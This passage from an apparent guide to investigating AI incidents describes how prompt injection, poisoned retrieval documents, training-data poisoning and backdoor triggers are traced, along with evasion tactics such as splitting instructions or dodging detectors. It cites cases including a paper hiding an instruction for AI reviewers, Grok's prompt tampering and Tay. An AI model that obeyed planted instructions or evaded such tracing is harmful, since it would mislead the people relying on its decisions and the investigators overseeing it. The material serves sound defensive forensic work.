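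This method reached an AUC of 0.9. It found eight lasting changes in 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

For most commercial endpoints, nobody outside the company knows which model is running, so it is hard to measure how often a check gets it wrong. For *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built six endpoints of their own, three of which secretly served a substitute model.

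| Test | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Substitutes missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap, which matches answers to known models | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.7% | 18.7% |

Zhang and colleagues also checked 24 endpoints run by three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed to match the claimed model. Endpoints that matched could still behave abnormally. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from 84% to about 37%. They suspect the resellers limited how much reasoning the model could do before answering.

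These error rates apply to a single test. If the insurer ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day for a 92-day quarter, it should expect four or five false alarms even if nothing changed. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but miss more real changes. Intermittent changes are even harder to detect. Cai and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from a quantized model.

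### Who made the change

A mismatch shows that something changed, but an attacker is only one possible cause. The investigator needs the organisation's internal records to find out who or what was responsible.

| Explanation | Access logs | Review records | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | A valid account on an unfamiliar device, or a new account | No request for the change | Often soon after a theft of passwords |
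| Insider without authority | The employee's own account and usual device | No approval, or a bypassed review | Often outside any planned release |
| Authorised edit | An account with the right permissions | An approval that matches the live text | Usually during a planned release |
| Accident | A deployment tool or maintenance job | An approval for some other purpose | Just after an update or restart |

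Each of these typical patterns has exceptions. An intruder with a stolen password can look like an employee, and a manager can approve an edit after the harm and backdate the form. People who can change the system may also be able to change its logs, so the investigator should compare the logs with records that the suspect does not control, such as those of an outside login service.

Suppose the log shows that a claims handler's account added the planted page on 10 August. The handler was on leave, and the login came from a device the insurer had never registered. That points to an intruder, although the handler may have shared the password. The page also can't explain any denials made before that date. Forty days of the quarter had already passed, so if the 1,100 wrongful denials were spread evenly, about 480 came before the page was added.

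Asking who could benefit can generate leads, but the answer is weak evidence of the cause. A wrongful denial saves the insurer money whether an intruder, a manager or a bug caused it.

### Grok's two explanations

In 2025, xAI gave two kinds of explanation for Grok's misbehavior. For the "white genocide" replies in May, the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt for X's Grok bot, made at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's claim that the change bypassed the review process for prompts. If so, this was tampering, probably by an insider.

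In July, after Grok posted antisemitic messages, xAI blamed an update to a code path upstream of the bot. It said old code had made the bot susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones, and that the underlying language model was not at fault. By this account the cause was a malfunction, but it would be a specification error if somebody had knowingly approved the instructions in that code.

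Outsiders could verify very little of either explanation. In May they could see what Grok wrote and when, which was consistent with an edit early that morning. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that many of the replies were deleted, so even this evidence was incomplete. The access logs and review records that could identify the editor stayed inside the company.

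xAI later published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports. Readers can examine the published text, but they can't confirm that the bot uses it or find out who edited the version of 14 May.

Grok also told a user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to discuss the topic, according to SpaceDaily. A model receives its system prompt as input, so the reply was some evidence that the prompt contained such an instruction, as xAI later acknowledged. The reply didn't show who had written or approved the instruction. SpaceDaily also notes that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had made similar accusations about South Africa. That may suggest a motive, but it doesn't show whether someone senior ordered the change or an employee acted alone.

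The July explanation was even harder to check, because it concerned internal code. Testing the models that xAI sells to developers would not have shown whether either explanation was true, since the company said both faults were in the instructions or software around the bot on X.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three overlapping bugs and says the company never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

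- **Routing:** The service sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window. The company's status page, which Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes, says that a bug affected "a small percentage" of requests from 5 August and more from 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.
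- **Corrupted output:** A wrong server setting made the models produce tokens that did not belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code.
- **Token selection:** A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, sometimes made servers using Google's chips discard the likeliest next token.

The faults were hard to find partly because they produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, so one user could get poor answers while another saw nothing wrong. Its evaluations missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

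A few test queries can easily miss an intermittent fault. Even in the worst hour, there was about a 17% chance that ten independent requests would all avoid the routing error (0.84 to the tenth power). An investigator would also need to know which service a customer used, because the repair reached customers at different times. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix was not complete on Amazon's Bedrock service until 18 September, according to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*.

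Anthropic's explanation is more detailed than either of xAI's, so engineers can judge whether it is plausible. It is still the company's own account, and outsiders could confirm the symptoms more easily than the causes or the share of requests affected.

None of the three faults required a change to the weights, so a hash of the weights would have matched throughout. To detect a similar fault, the insurer would need to know which server handled each claim. If 16% of its summer claims had gone to a faulty server and the rest had kept the spring error rate of 5%, that server would have had to wrongly deny 42.5% of its claims to raise the overall rate to 11%. Grouping the denials by server would show whether any server had an error rate that high.

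## Looking for an attack through inputs or training data

An attacker can corrupt a system's decisions without touching its approved version. Someone might hide an instruction in a medical record that the system has to read to process a claim. Or someone might have planted examples in the model's training data before the insurer approved the model. In either case, the system's hashes would still match those of the approved version. A retrieval store is almost as hard to check if staff add pages every week, because it never matches its approved state and the investigator has to work out which of the new pages affected the decisions.

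| Route | Where it leaves traces | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or a poisoned document | The recorded context window, and the file or store that the text came from | Grey box |
| Poisoned training data | The training examples, and wrong outputs that resemble them | White box |
| Backdoor | The weights, and harm concentrated on inputs that share a trigger | Usually white box |

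Attackers often install a backdoor by poisoning the training data, so a single attack can leave traces in both the data and the weights.

### Finding the passage behind an output

Suppose the insurer logged the context window for the knee patient's claim, and it contains 200 passages of about 100 words each. To find the passage that led to the denial, an investigator can change which passages the model sees and measure how likely the model is to produce the same denial. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this. The simplest is to show the model one passage at a time. Another is to leave out one passage and keep the rest. A more thorough method calculates each passage's Shapley value by adding the passages one by one in a random order, recording how much each raises the probability of the denial, and averaging over many orders.

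Suppose two of the 200 passages matter, and the model either certainly denies the claim or certainly pays it. Each of the two would get these scores:

| Test | If either passage is enough | If denial takes both |
|---|---|---|
| One passage alone | 1 | 0 |
| Leave one out | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

Leaving out one passage at a time fails when either of two passages is enough to cause the behavior, for the same reason that the but-for test does. Attackers can easily create this situation by planting the same text several times. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction five times in long documents, 17% of the passages this method flagged were malicious (its precision), and it flagged 13% of the malicious passages (its recall).

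The Shapley value works in both columns, but calculating it for 200 passages takes a very large number of runs. TracLLM reduces the work by searching in groups:

1. Choose how many passages to report, such as five.
2. Divide the context into about twice that many groups.
3. Score each group with the Shapley value and the simpler tests.
4. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
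5. Split each remaining group in half and score again, until each group is a single passage.

With 200 passages, this takes about six rounds. Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that the search finds every responsible passage if the output needs all of them together or any one of them alone, and if the investigator asks for at least as many passages as there are responsible ones. Real models also produce less clear-cut cases, in which a passage only makes the output somewhat more likely.

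### Tracing by attention

As a language model writes each token, it assigns a weight to every earlier token, called attention, which controls how much that token affects the next step. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, use these weights to avoid most of the repeated runs. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model the recorded context followed by the recorded output.
2. For each token in the context, average the attention it receives from the output.
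3. Score each passage by its five highest-scoring tokens, because the rest are mostly noise.
4. Repeat with 30 random selections of 40% of the passages, and average the scores.

The random selections help when an attacker has planted several similar passages. These passages split the model's attention, so each looks less important than it is. A smaller selection usually contains fewer of them.

The table shows precision, recall and time per output on two sets of questions. In one, the researchers planted instructions in long documents. In the other, they planted documents with false information in a retrieval store.

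| Method | Planted instructions | Time | False documents | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 17% / 13% | 192 s | 27% / 27% | 27 s |
| One passage alone | 94% / 77% | 4 s | 77% / 77% | 2 s |
| TracLLM | 94% / 77% | 404 s | 80% / 80% | 135 s |
| AttnTrace | 99% / 81% | 22 s | 95% / 95% | 8 s |

For planted instructions, even a perfect method could have reached a recall of only about 80%, because each method reported five passages and some instructions ran across two. Showing the model one passage at a time did as well as TracLLM at finding these instructions, in a hundredth of the time. An investigator could reasonably start with that test and turn to slower ones if no passage stands out.

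The insurer can't see the attention weights of the developer's model, but it could run AttnTrace on an open model instead. With a small Llama model as the stand-in, the method found 92% of the malicious passages behind GPT-5's outputs. In another test, a real research paper contained a hidden instruction telling AI reviewers to praise it. GPT-4o-mini recommended accepting the paper, and AttnTrace ranked the passage containing the instruction first in the 18,350-word text. Such a test shows only which passage the stand-in attends to, so the investigator should confirm the result by removing the passage and rerunning the original model.

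### From the passage to its source

Investigators sometimes need the exact words an attacker inserted. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits a text wherever its meaning shifts, uses a trained detector to find the pieces that contain instructions, and then searches for nearby pieces that don't fit the surrounding text. On a standard set of attacks, precision and recall were both at least 95%. In a harder test with an agent that used the messaging service Slack, recall fell to 73%, but removing the text the method found still stopped nearly all the attacks.

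Those texts were mostly short. When Wang, Geng and colleagues ran PromptLocate on long documents, about 1,093 of the 1,173 tokens it flagged were not part of the attack. It also looks for instructions, so it would miss a planted page that only makes a false claim, such as a made-up limit on physiotherapy sessions.

If the passage came from a retrieval store, the store may contain others like it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, treats tracing an attack to documents as a separate task from tracing it within the context. RAGForensics, the method in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), retrieves the documents most relevant to the question and identifies any that led to the wrong answer. It then retrieves again, because removing one poisoned document can bring up another that had ranked just below it, and stops when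 none of the top results is poisoned.

RAGForensics works backwards from an answer somebody already suspects. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a successor, TRACE, that can search documents without being given the wrong answer. This would help the insurer if it wanted to check its document store before rechecking any claims.

### Why influence does not prove an attack

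All of these experiments measured precision on outputs that the researchers knew an attack had caused. A method that always reports the five most influential passages will also report five when there was no attack. For a correct denial, the top passage might well be the genuine guideline that justifies it.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem on tools that treat the influence of outside text as a warning sign. In one example, a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. The agent may get her account number from the user or look it up with a banking tool, but the user has authorised the same transfer either way. In all 24 matched cases of this kind, moving the necessary detail from the user's request to a tool's result made the action look more like an attack. On average, this move changed the score more than switching to an unauthorised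 action did.

An investigator therefore needs to know both what drove the action and whether anyone had authorised it. If the trace leads to the page requiring a second surgeon's opinion, the investigator should then check who added the page and who approved it. A detector can help sort the results, but it works better on a few passages than on a whole file. Wang, Geng and colleagues found that the detector DataSentinel flagged every clean long document as an attack. When they gave it only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6% of the clean documents and missed 0% to 21% of the attacks, depending on the type.

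### Following an agent's actions backwards

An agent may read a hidden instruction early in a task and do the damage many steps later, with legitimate work in between. Language models can't reliably identify the responsible step by reading the transcript. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports a best accuracy of about 14% on one benchmark.

Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, use a more structured procedure:

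1. Start from the harmful action and go back to the user request that came before it.
2. Use the agent's recorded reasoning to link each action to the material that prompted it.
3. Work out what the request authorised, then check each action's type, target and conditions against it.
4. Follow the unauthorised actions backwards to the earliest one.
5. Report an injection only if the trail begins with material from outside, such as a web page or email.

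If the trail begins anywhere else, the tool doesn't report an injection, because the agent may have misunderstood the task or made an error.

In a test with 600 successful attacks hidden among the records of 1,800 ordinary requests, AgentTracer detected 97% of the attacks and found the exact entry point in 94%. It correctly identified 90% of the actions in the attacks, and 94% of the actions it listed belonged to an attack. In a smaller comparison, a general-purpose coding agent found the entry point 70% of the time.

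They also ran the authorisation check on 394 steps from tasks with no attack. It wrongly flagged 13 of the 369 legitimate steps, or 3.5%. In the other 25 steps, the agent had departed from the request without being attacked. Unauthorised behaviour by itself is therefore weak evidence of an attack. They did not run the full procedure on harmful actions with innocent causes, so how often it would wrongly report an attack is unknown.

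AgentTracer needs the agent's recorded reasoning, which the insurer may not have and which may not reflect what drove the decision. It would also need a clear account of what the insurer had authorised. If the system prompt tells the agent to follow whatever the retrieval store contains, a planted guideline could look authorised.

### Tracing poisoned training data

Chandrasekaran and colleagues distinguish indiscriminate poisoning, which makes a model worse overall, from targeted poisoning, which makes it fail on chosen inputs. Targeted poisoning of the insurer's model might show up as wrongful denials concentrated on one treatment or clinic. The investigator then has to find the poisoned training examples, which may be a few dozen among millions.

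*Poison Forensics*, by Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), is an early method for doing this. It starts from one wrong output and eliminates innocent data:

1. Group the training examples by their effect on the model's weights.
2. Make the model unlearn one group, by adjusting the weights to approximate a model that never saw it.
3. If the wrong output is at least as likely as before, discard the group as innocent.
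4. Divide the remaining examples into new groups and repeat until no more can go.

Retraining the model without each group would be more exact but far too slow. On image and malware classifiers, the method had precision above 98% and recall above 96% against six kinds of poisoning.

It did much worse on a model that completes computer code, where Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) found in *Beware What You Autocomplete* that it missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned examples, depending on the attack. They were comparing it with their own competing method, on a task it wasn't designed for, but code completion is closer than sorting images to the work of modern language models.

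The paper's own method, CodeTracer, compares what the code in the bad output does with what the code in the training files does. A language model first describes the unsafe behaviour in the bad output. A search then picks out the 500 training files with the most similar code, and a language model checks each for the same behaviour. CodeTracer missed no more than 3% of the poisoned files in the main tests and cost about 33 cents per bad output.

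In one of those tests, CodeTracer found nearly all of the 20 poisoned files, but it also flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean ones. That is a false-positive rate of only 0.05%, yet about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean. Programmers often write insecure code by mistake, so some clean files may have contained the same flaw. Similarity alone can't show that a file caused the output, or that anyone planted it. The researchers also found that removing the flagged files cut the attack's success rate to 3% or less, which is better evidence of cause.

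Both methods require the training data, so only the developer could use them on the insurer's model. If the same weights ran in the spring and the summer, poisoned data could not explain the increase unless something else also changed, such as more claims setting off the planted behaviour.

### Searching a model for a backdoor

An investigator who doesn't have the training data can still look for a backdoor's trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic method for image classifiers. For each label, the investigator searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to almost any image it is added to. A label that needs a much smaller pattern than most others is suspicious, because a backdoor lets a small trigger change the model's answer on almost any image.

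Language models are harder to search. A model with 100,000 possible tokens has 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers, and the investigator may not know what the backdoor makes the model do. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), from Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner that narrows the search. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training text. It then tests phrases from those fragments for the unusual attention and output patterns that triggers cause. It needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger. According to Microsoft, it works best when the backdoor produces a fixed output, so it may work less well when the backdoor makes the model write a different denial letter for each patient.

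After an incident, the investigator can start from some harmful outputs. The insurer could look for words or features that are much more common in wrongly denied claims than in others, then add them to copies of claims the system had approved. If one phrase turns many unrelated approvals into denials, it behaves like a trigger.

A trigger may still be an accident. If every training claim from a particular clinic happened to be fraudulent, the model could learn to deny any claim that mentions the clinic. The clinic's name would then work like a planted trigger. To tell an accident from an attack, an investigator has to trace how those examples got into the training data.

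### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and 2% of the models it checks have a backdoor. For every 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Clean | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27%, are correct. The scanner is fairly accurate, but clean models are so much more common that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than real ones.

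A second scanner with the same error rates, run on the 67 flagged models, would flag about 16 backdoored models and two or three clean ones, so about 87% of the models flagged twice would be backdoored. This assumes that the scanners make independent mistakes, but both could react to the same accidental trigger.

The 2% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for deployed models. The figure should be higher for a model that has just failed in a suspicious way, and Bayes' rule, the formula behind this calculation, can account for that evidence.

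### What a clean search is worth

In the same example, 2 of the 933 models that pass the scan have a backdoor, so a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 2% to about 0.2%. But if an attacker had designed the backdoor to avoid this scanner, and the scanner caught only 20% of such models, a clean result would lower the probability only to about 1.7%.

A search that finds nothing can be much stronger evidence about a pattern than about a single case. If a hidden instruction had caused all 600 of the insurer's extra denials, it would account for about 55% of the 1,100 wrongful denials. If tracing finds the instruction in 90% of the claims it affected, the chance of checking ten wrongful denials at random and finding nothing would be (1 − 0.55 × 0.9)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Finding nothing in ten files would therefore nearly rule out the instruction as the cause of the whole increase,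 although it could still have caused a few denials. The calculation requires a random sample from the whole summer, which the insurer can't take if most of its logs have expired.

It fails altogether if the attacker can hide from the tracing method, because all ten searches will then miss for the same reason. An attacker might try to hide by splitting an instruction into harmless-looking parts that only work together. Wang, Geng and colleagues tested this with four parts in each document. On one set of questions, AttnTrace still had a recall of 87% and a precision of 78%. Reporting ten passages instead of five raised recall to 98% but cut precision to 44%. They found that RAGForensics performed poorly, because it judges each text separately.

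Attackers can also prevent an investigation from starting, or misdirect it. Jia and colleagues point out that if tracing begins only when a detector raises an alarm, an attacker can prevent it by evading the detector. Gao, Quan and colleagues acknowledge that someone could invent a report of a bad output to cast suspicion on harmless training files, and recommend that a person screen the reports. Drift detectors, which monitor incoming data for ordinary change, can be attacked too.

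An attack on an image or another numerical input may contain no suspicious text. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, altered images and malware files until classifiers got them wrong, then used standard explanation methods to see which features had caused the errors. For about 45% of the altered inputs, the explanations matched the changes poorly, so an investigator who relied on them would often have examined the wrong features.

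Some methods have withstood attacks designed to defeat them. Wang, Geng and colleagues optimised malicious passages to draw as little of the model's attention as possible while still working, and AttnTrace found every passage that succeeded. But they designed the attack themselves and tried it on only one small model, so a determined outsider might create a more effective one.

### Microsoft's Tay

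On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with people on Twitter. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and the company took it offline. Peter Lee, who led Microsoft's research division, explained the failure two days later in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that exploited a vulnerability, but also said Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack" and took responsibility for not foreseeing it.

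There is public evidence that Tay was attacked. Users of the message board 4chan encouraged one another to send it abusive material. Many of its worst posts were replies that copied the words of people who had told it to repeat after them.

Tay's repeat command also supports Microsoft's admission of an oversight. Any single user could use it to make Tay post almost anything, so the coordinated campaign probably increased the number of offensive posts but does less to explain why they were possible. Without the command, the campaign would have lost its easiest method.

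The command can't explain everything Tay said, however. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay composed a reply linking him to Hitler, though the question hadn't mentioned Hitler. Tay might have learned this from hostile users that day, which would mean the attack changed what Tay learned as well as what it repeated. Or it might have drawn on material that Microsoft had supplied before the launch, in which case part of the harm had nothing to do with the attack.

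The setting may have contributed too. Lee wrote that Microsoft's earlier chatbot XiaoIce had about 40 million users in China, and that the company had wondered how such a system would do in a very different culture. XiaoIce's success in China was limited evidence that the design would be safe on an American social network.

Whether the users' behaviour counts as tampering is also debatable. They deliberately changed what Tay did, but they did so through a channel that Microsoft had opened to the public for that purpose. The word "attack" fairly describes their intent, but it doesn't necessarily mean they broke any rule Microsoft had set.

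Lee's post did not identify the vulnerability or include any logs. To check his account, an investigator would need the timestamped messages Tay received and a record of what it learned from them. The investigator could then sort the offensive posts by whether Tay copied them on command, composed them from what users had taught it, or composed them from what it already contained at launch.

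## Testing whether the world changed after deployment

The insurer's summer claims may have differed from its spring claims without anyone attacking the system. A few standard statistical tests can usually establish whether the data changed. Working out how much of the harm the change explains is harder and requires knowing which decisions were wrong.

Suppose severe summer storms led to many more claims for emergency treatment. Routine claims, such as the knee patient's, fell from 90% of the total to 60%, while storm claims rose from 10% to 40%.

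### Three kinds of shift

Call the input that the system receives X and the right answer Y. For the insurer, X is a claim file and Y is whether the policy covers the claim. P(X) is how common each kind of file is, P(Y) is how common each right answer is, and P(Y|X) is how likely each answer is for a given file. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of shift:

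- In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Storm claims become more common, but the policy still covers the same treatments.
- In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y), the mix of files that goes with each answer, stays the same. More patients claim for treatment that the policy excludes, but a typical excluded claim looks as it did before.
- In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes. The policy starts to cover twenty physiotherapy sessions instead of ten, so the right answer for the same file changes from "deny" to "pay".

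These often occur together. For example, if storm claims are valid more often than routine ones, an increase in storm claims changes both P(X) and P(Y).

The hospitals' new discharge form would be concept drift for the system, because an empty reasons box no longer means what it used to, even though the patients and the policy are the same.

### Comparing two periods

A two-sample test measures how different two sets of data are, then calculates how often chance would produce a difference that large. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes two common ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the two sets on one number, such as the amount claimed. For every amount, it calculates the share of each quarter's claims that were at or below that amount. Its result is the largest gap between the two quarters' shares. If 70% of spring claims and 45% of summer claims were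 for $1,000 or less, the result would be at least 25 percentage points.

Running this test on each feature separately misses changes in how the features relate to each other. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can catch them because it compares whole records. It checks whether claims from the same quarter are more alike than claims from different quarters. Model Equality Testing uses a similar comparison on a model's answers.

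For data in categories, companies often use the population stability index (PSI). If a category's share is p in one period and q in the other, the index adds up (p − q) × ln(p/q) over all categories. For the insurer:

PSI = (0.9 − 0.6) × ln(0.9/0.6) + (0.1 − 0.4) × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.10 means little change and an index of 0.25 or more calls for action. Ba (2026) points out in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that these thresholds have no statistical justification, because the risk of a false alarm depends on the number of categories and the sample sizes. To test for a change statistically, the investigator multiplies the index by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the numbers of claims in the two periods. With 10,000 claims in each quarter, the multiplier is 5,000 and the result is about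 2,690. With two categories, chance alone would produce a result above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the mix of claims clearly changed.

### Why a significant shift may be harmless

The same test can also detect changes that hardly matter. Suppose storm claims had risen only from 10% to 11%. At the spring error rates given below, this would have raised the overall error rate from 5% to 5.1%. The PSI would be about 0.001, but whether the test called it significant would depend on the number of claims:

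| Claims in each quarter | Test result | Above 3.84? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | No |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 532 | Yes |

Two periods are never exactly alike, and a large enough sample makes almost any real difference statistically significant. *Partial Wasserstein and Maximum Mean Discrepancy distances for bridging the gap* (2021) reports p-values as low as 10⁻¹⁰ in practical cases where a person inspecting the data would see no relevant drift.

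In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on 14 datasets with known shifts. In seven of them, accuracy fell by less than about 4.8 percentage points, which they counted as harmless. A version of the MMD test raised an alarm every time on five of those seven, including one where the shift had made the model 9.4 points more accurate.

A method called CALD briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new data while staying correct on a set of old cases. If the model can do both easily, the new data probably differ from the old. The better of CALD's two versions caught at least 99% of the shifted batches in six of the seven datasets where the shift was harmful, but it raised false alarms nearly every time on two of the datasets where the shift was harmless. Nguyen and colleagues argue that no monitor of this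 kind can track harm perfectly without the right answers. A shift does damage only if it brings more of the cases that the model gets wrong, and a monitor can't identify those cases from the inputs alone.

The insurer's reviewers rechecked every decision, so it has the right answers and can test directly for a rise in errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a continuous monitor based on this principle. The monitor raises an alarm only when the error rate has risen too far above its original level, however much the inputs have changed.

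Even a large shift can coincide with the harm without causing it. The storms came in the same summer as the insurer's new instruction to deny incomplete claims. To tell how much the storms contributed, the investigator has to break the errors down by type of claim.

### Dividing the insurer's increase

The reviewers' results, sorted by type of claim, are:

| | Share in spring | Error in spring | Share in summer | Error in summer |
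|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine claims | 90% | 4% | 60% | 6% |
| Storm claims | 10% | 14% | 40% | 18.5% |
| All claims | 100% | 5% | 100% | 11% |

Both the mix of claims and the error rate within each type changed. If only the mix had changed, the overall error rate would have been the spring error rates applied to the summer mix, or 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 14% = 8%. If only the error rates had changed, it would have been the summer error rates applied to the spring mix, or 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 18.5% = 7.25%.

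The mix alone therefore adds 3 percentage points and the error rates alone add 2.25, but the total increase is 6. The remaining 0.75 comes from the two changes acting together, since the extra storm claims arrived just as the system got worse at judging them. The order of the calculation determines which change the 0.75 is counted under. If the mix changes first, it accounts for 3 points and the error rates for the other 3. If the error rates change first, they account for 2.25 points and the mix for 3.75.

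Averaging the results from both orders attributes 3.375 points to the change in mix and 2.625 to higher error within each type, or about 338 and 262 of the 600 extra denials. This average is the Shapley value, which investigators also use to score how much each passage contributed to an output.

Chance can't easily explain the 2.625 points, because the 95% range, allowing for random variation in the error rates, is roughly 1.8 to 3.4. The storms brought more of the claims that the system handles badly, but they don't explain why it also got worse at routine claims. The investigator can look for the cause of that decline by replaying claims under altered conditions.

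The weather doesn't excuse the other 3.375 points either, because the system was already wrong about 14% of storm claims in the spring, and the insurer could have found this out before the storms came.

### Methods for more complicated data

Real data have many features, and several may shift at once. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, extend the Shapley calculation to this case:

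1. Draw a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others.
2. Use it to split the data into separate parts, such as the distribution of patients' ages and the distribution of vital signs at each age.
3. For every combination of parts, estimate the model's error if only those parts had shifted. This involves giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new data.
4. Average each part's effect over all the orders in which the parts could shift.

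They tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The model was trained on data from hospitals in the US Midwest and applied in the South. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, and the method attributed 29.5% of the rise in error to age. When they added older patients to the training data, the performance gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%.

The result depends on the causal graph, which the investigator has to know or assume. Zhang and colleagues show that two different causal processes can produce the same fall in performance, and that investigators generally can't tell which one did from the data alone. Step 3 also fails for cases with no counterpart in the old data. If no spring claim involved a flooded hospital, reweighting can't show how the system would have treated one.

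Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the two periods only on cases common to both. They weight each kind of case by pq/(p + q), where p and q are its shares before and after, so a kind that is rare in either period counts for little. The fall in performance then splits into three parts:

- a shift towards cases that were familiar but hard
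- a change in the error rate on the shared cases
- poor performance on cases that were rare or absent before

The insurer's shared mix is about 82% routine claims and 18% storm claims. On that mix, the overall error rate is 5.82% using the spring error rates and 8.27% using the summer ones, so higher error within each claim type accounts for 2.45 points of the increase. The change in mix accounts for the other 3.55 points, of which 0.82 comes from the first part of the split and 2.73 from the third.

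| Method | Points due to the mix | Points due to higher error |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Change the error rates first | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| Average of both orders | 3.375 | 2.625 |
| Shared mix | 3.55 | 2.45 |

All four divisions are arithmetically correct, but an insurer that wanted to blame the weather would choose the second row. The investigator should therefore choose the method before seeing the results, and report how much the other methods' results differ.

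The result also depends on the choice of categories. In one test, Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who had a job, leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% there but 61% in Maryland. Much of the real difference was that people in Maryland tend to be more educated, but the method attributed the drop to a change in P(Y|X), as if the same kind of person had different job prospects in each state. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland. Similarly, if the summer's storm injuries were more severe than the spring's, some of the insurer's 2.625 points would actually be due to a change in the mix.

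Averages can also hide a group for which the model has become much worse. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, first test whether there is any such group of sizeable proportions, and then which variables could explain the decline. The investigator has to decide in advance how large a group and how large a decline would matter, which prevents alarms over trivial changes. For the insurer, such a test might show that errors rose mainly at a few hospitals. *ShapShift* (2026) also works by subgroup, but it explains changes in a model's predictions rather than in its performance. A rise in denials is such a change, but it doesn't necessarily mean that wrongful denials have risen.

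These methods assume that the same model ran in both periods. If it didn't, a change in the system could look like a change in the world, which is one reason to compare the running version with the approved one first. *TRACE* (2026), unrelated to the document-tracing tool of the same name, separates the effect of the new model from the effect of the new data when a company replaces its model.

### A changed world or a broken pipeline

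A shift in the recorded data may also come from the software that records it. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) give the example of a music service that predicts which users will cancel. If users listen less, their recorded activity falls and they become more likely to cancel. Recorded activity also falls if a database error replaces some users' activity with zero, even though they are listening as much as before. The data can look the same whether the world changed or the software malfunctioned.

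They simulated both and then estimated the model's performance without using the right answers. One estimation method, importance weighting, assumes that the population changed. The other, optimal transport, assumes that only the recording changed. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1:

| What really changed | Assuming no effect | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
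|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

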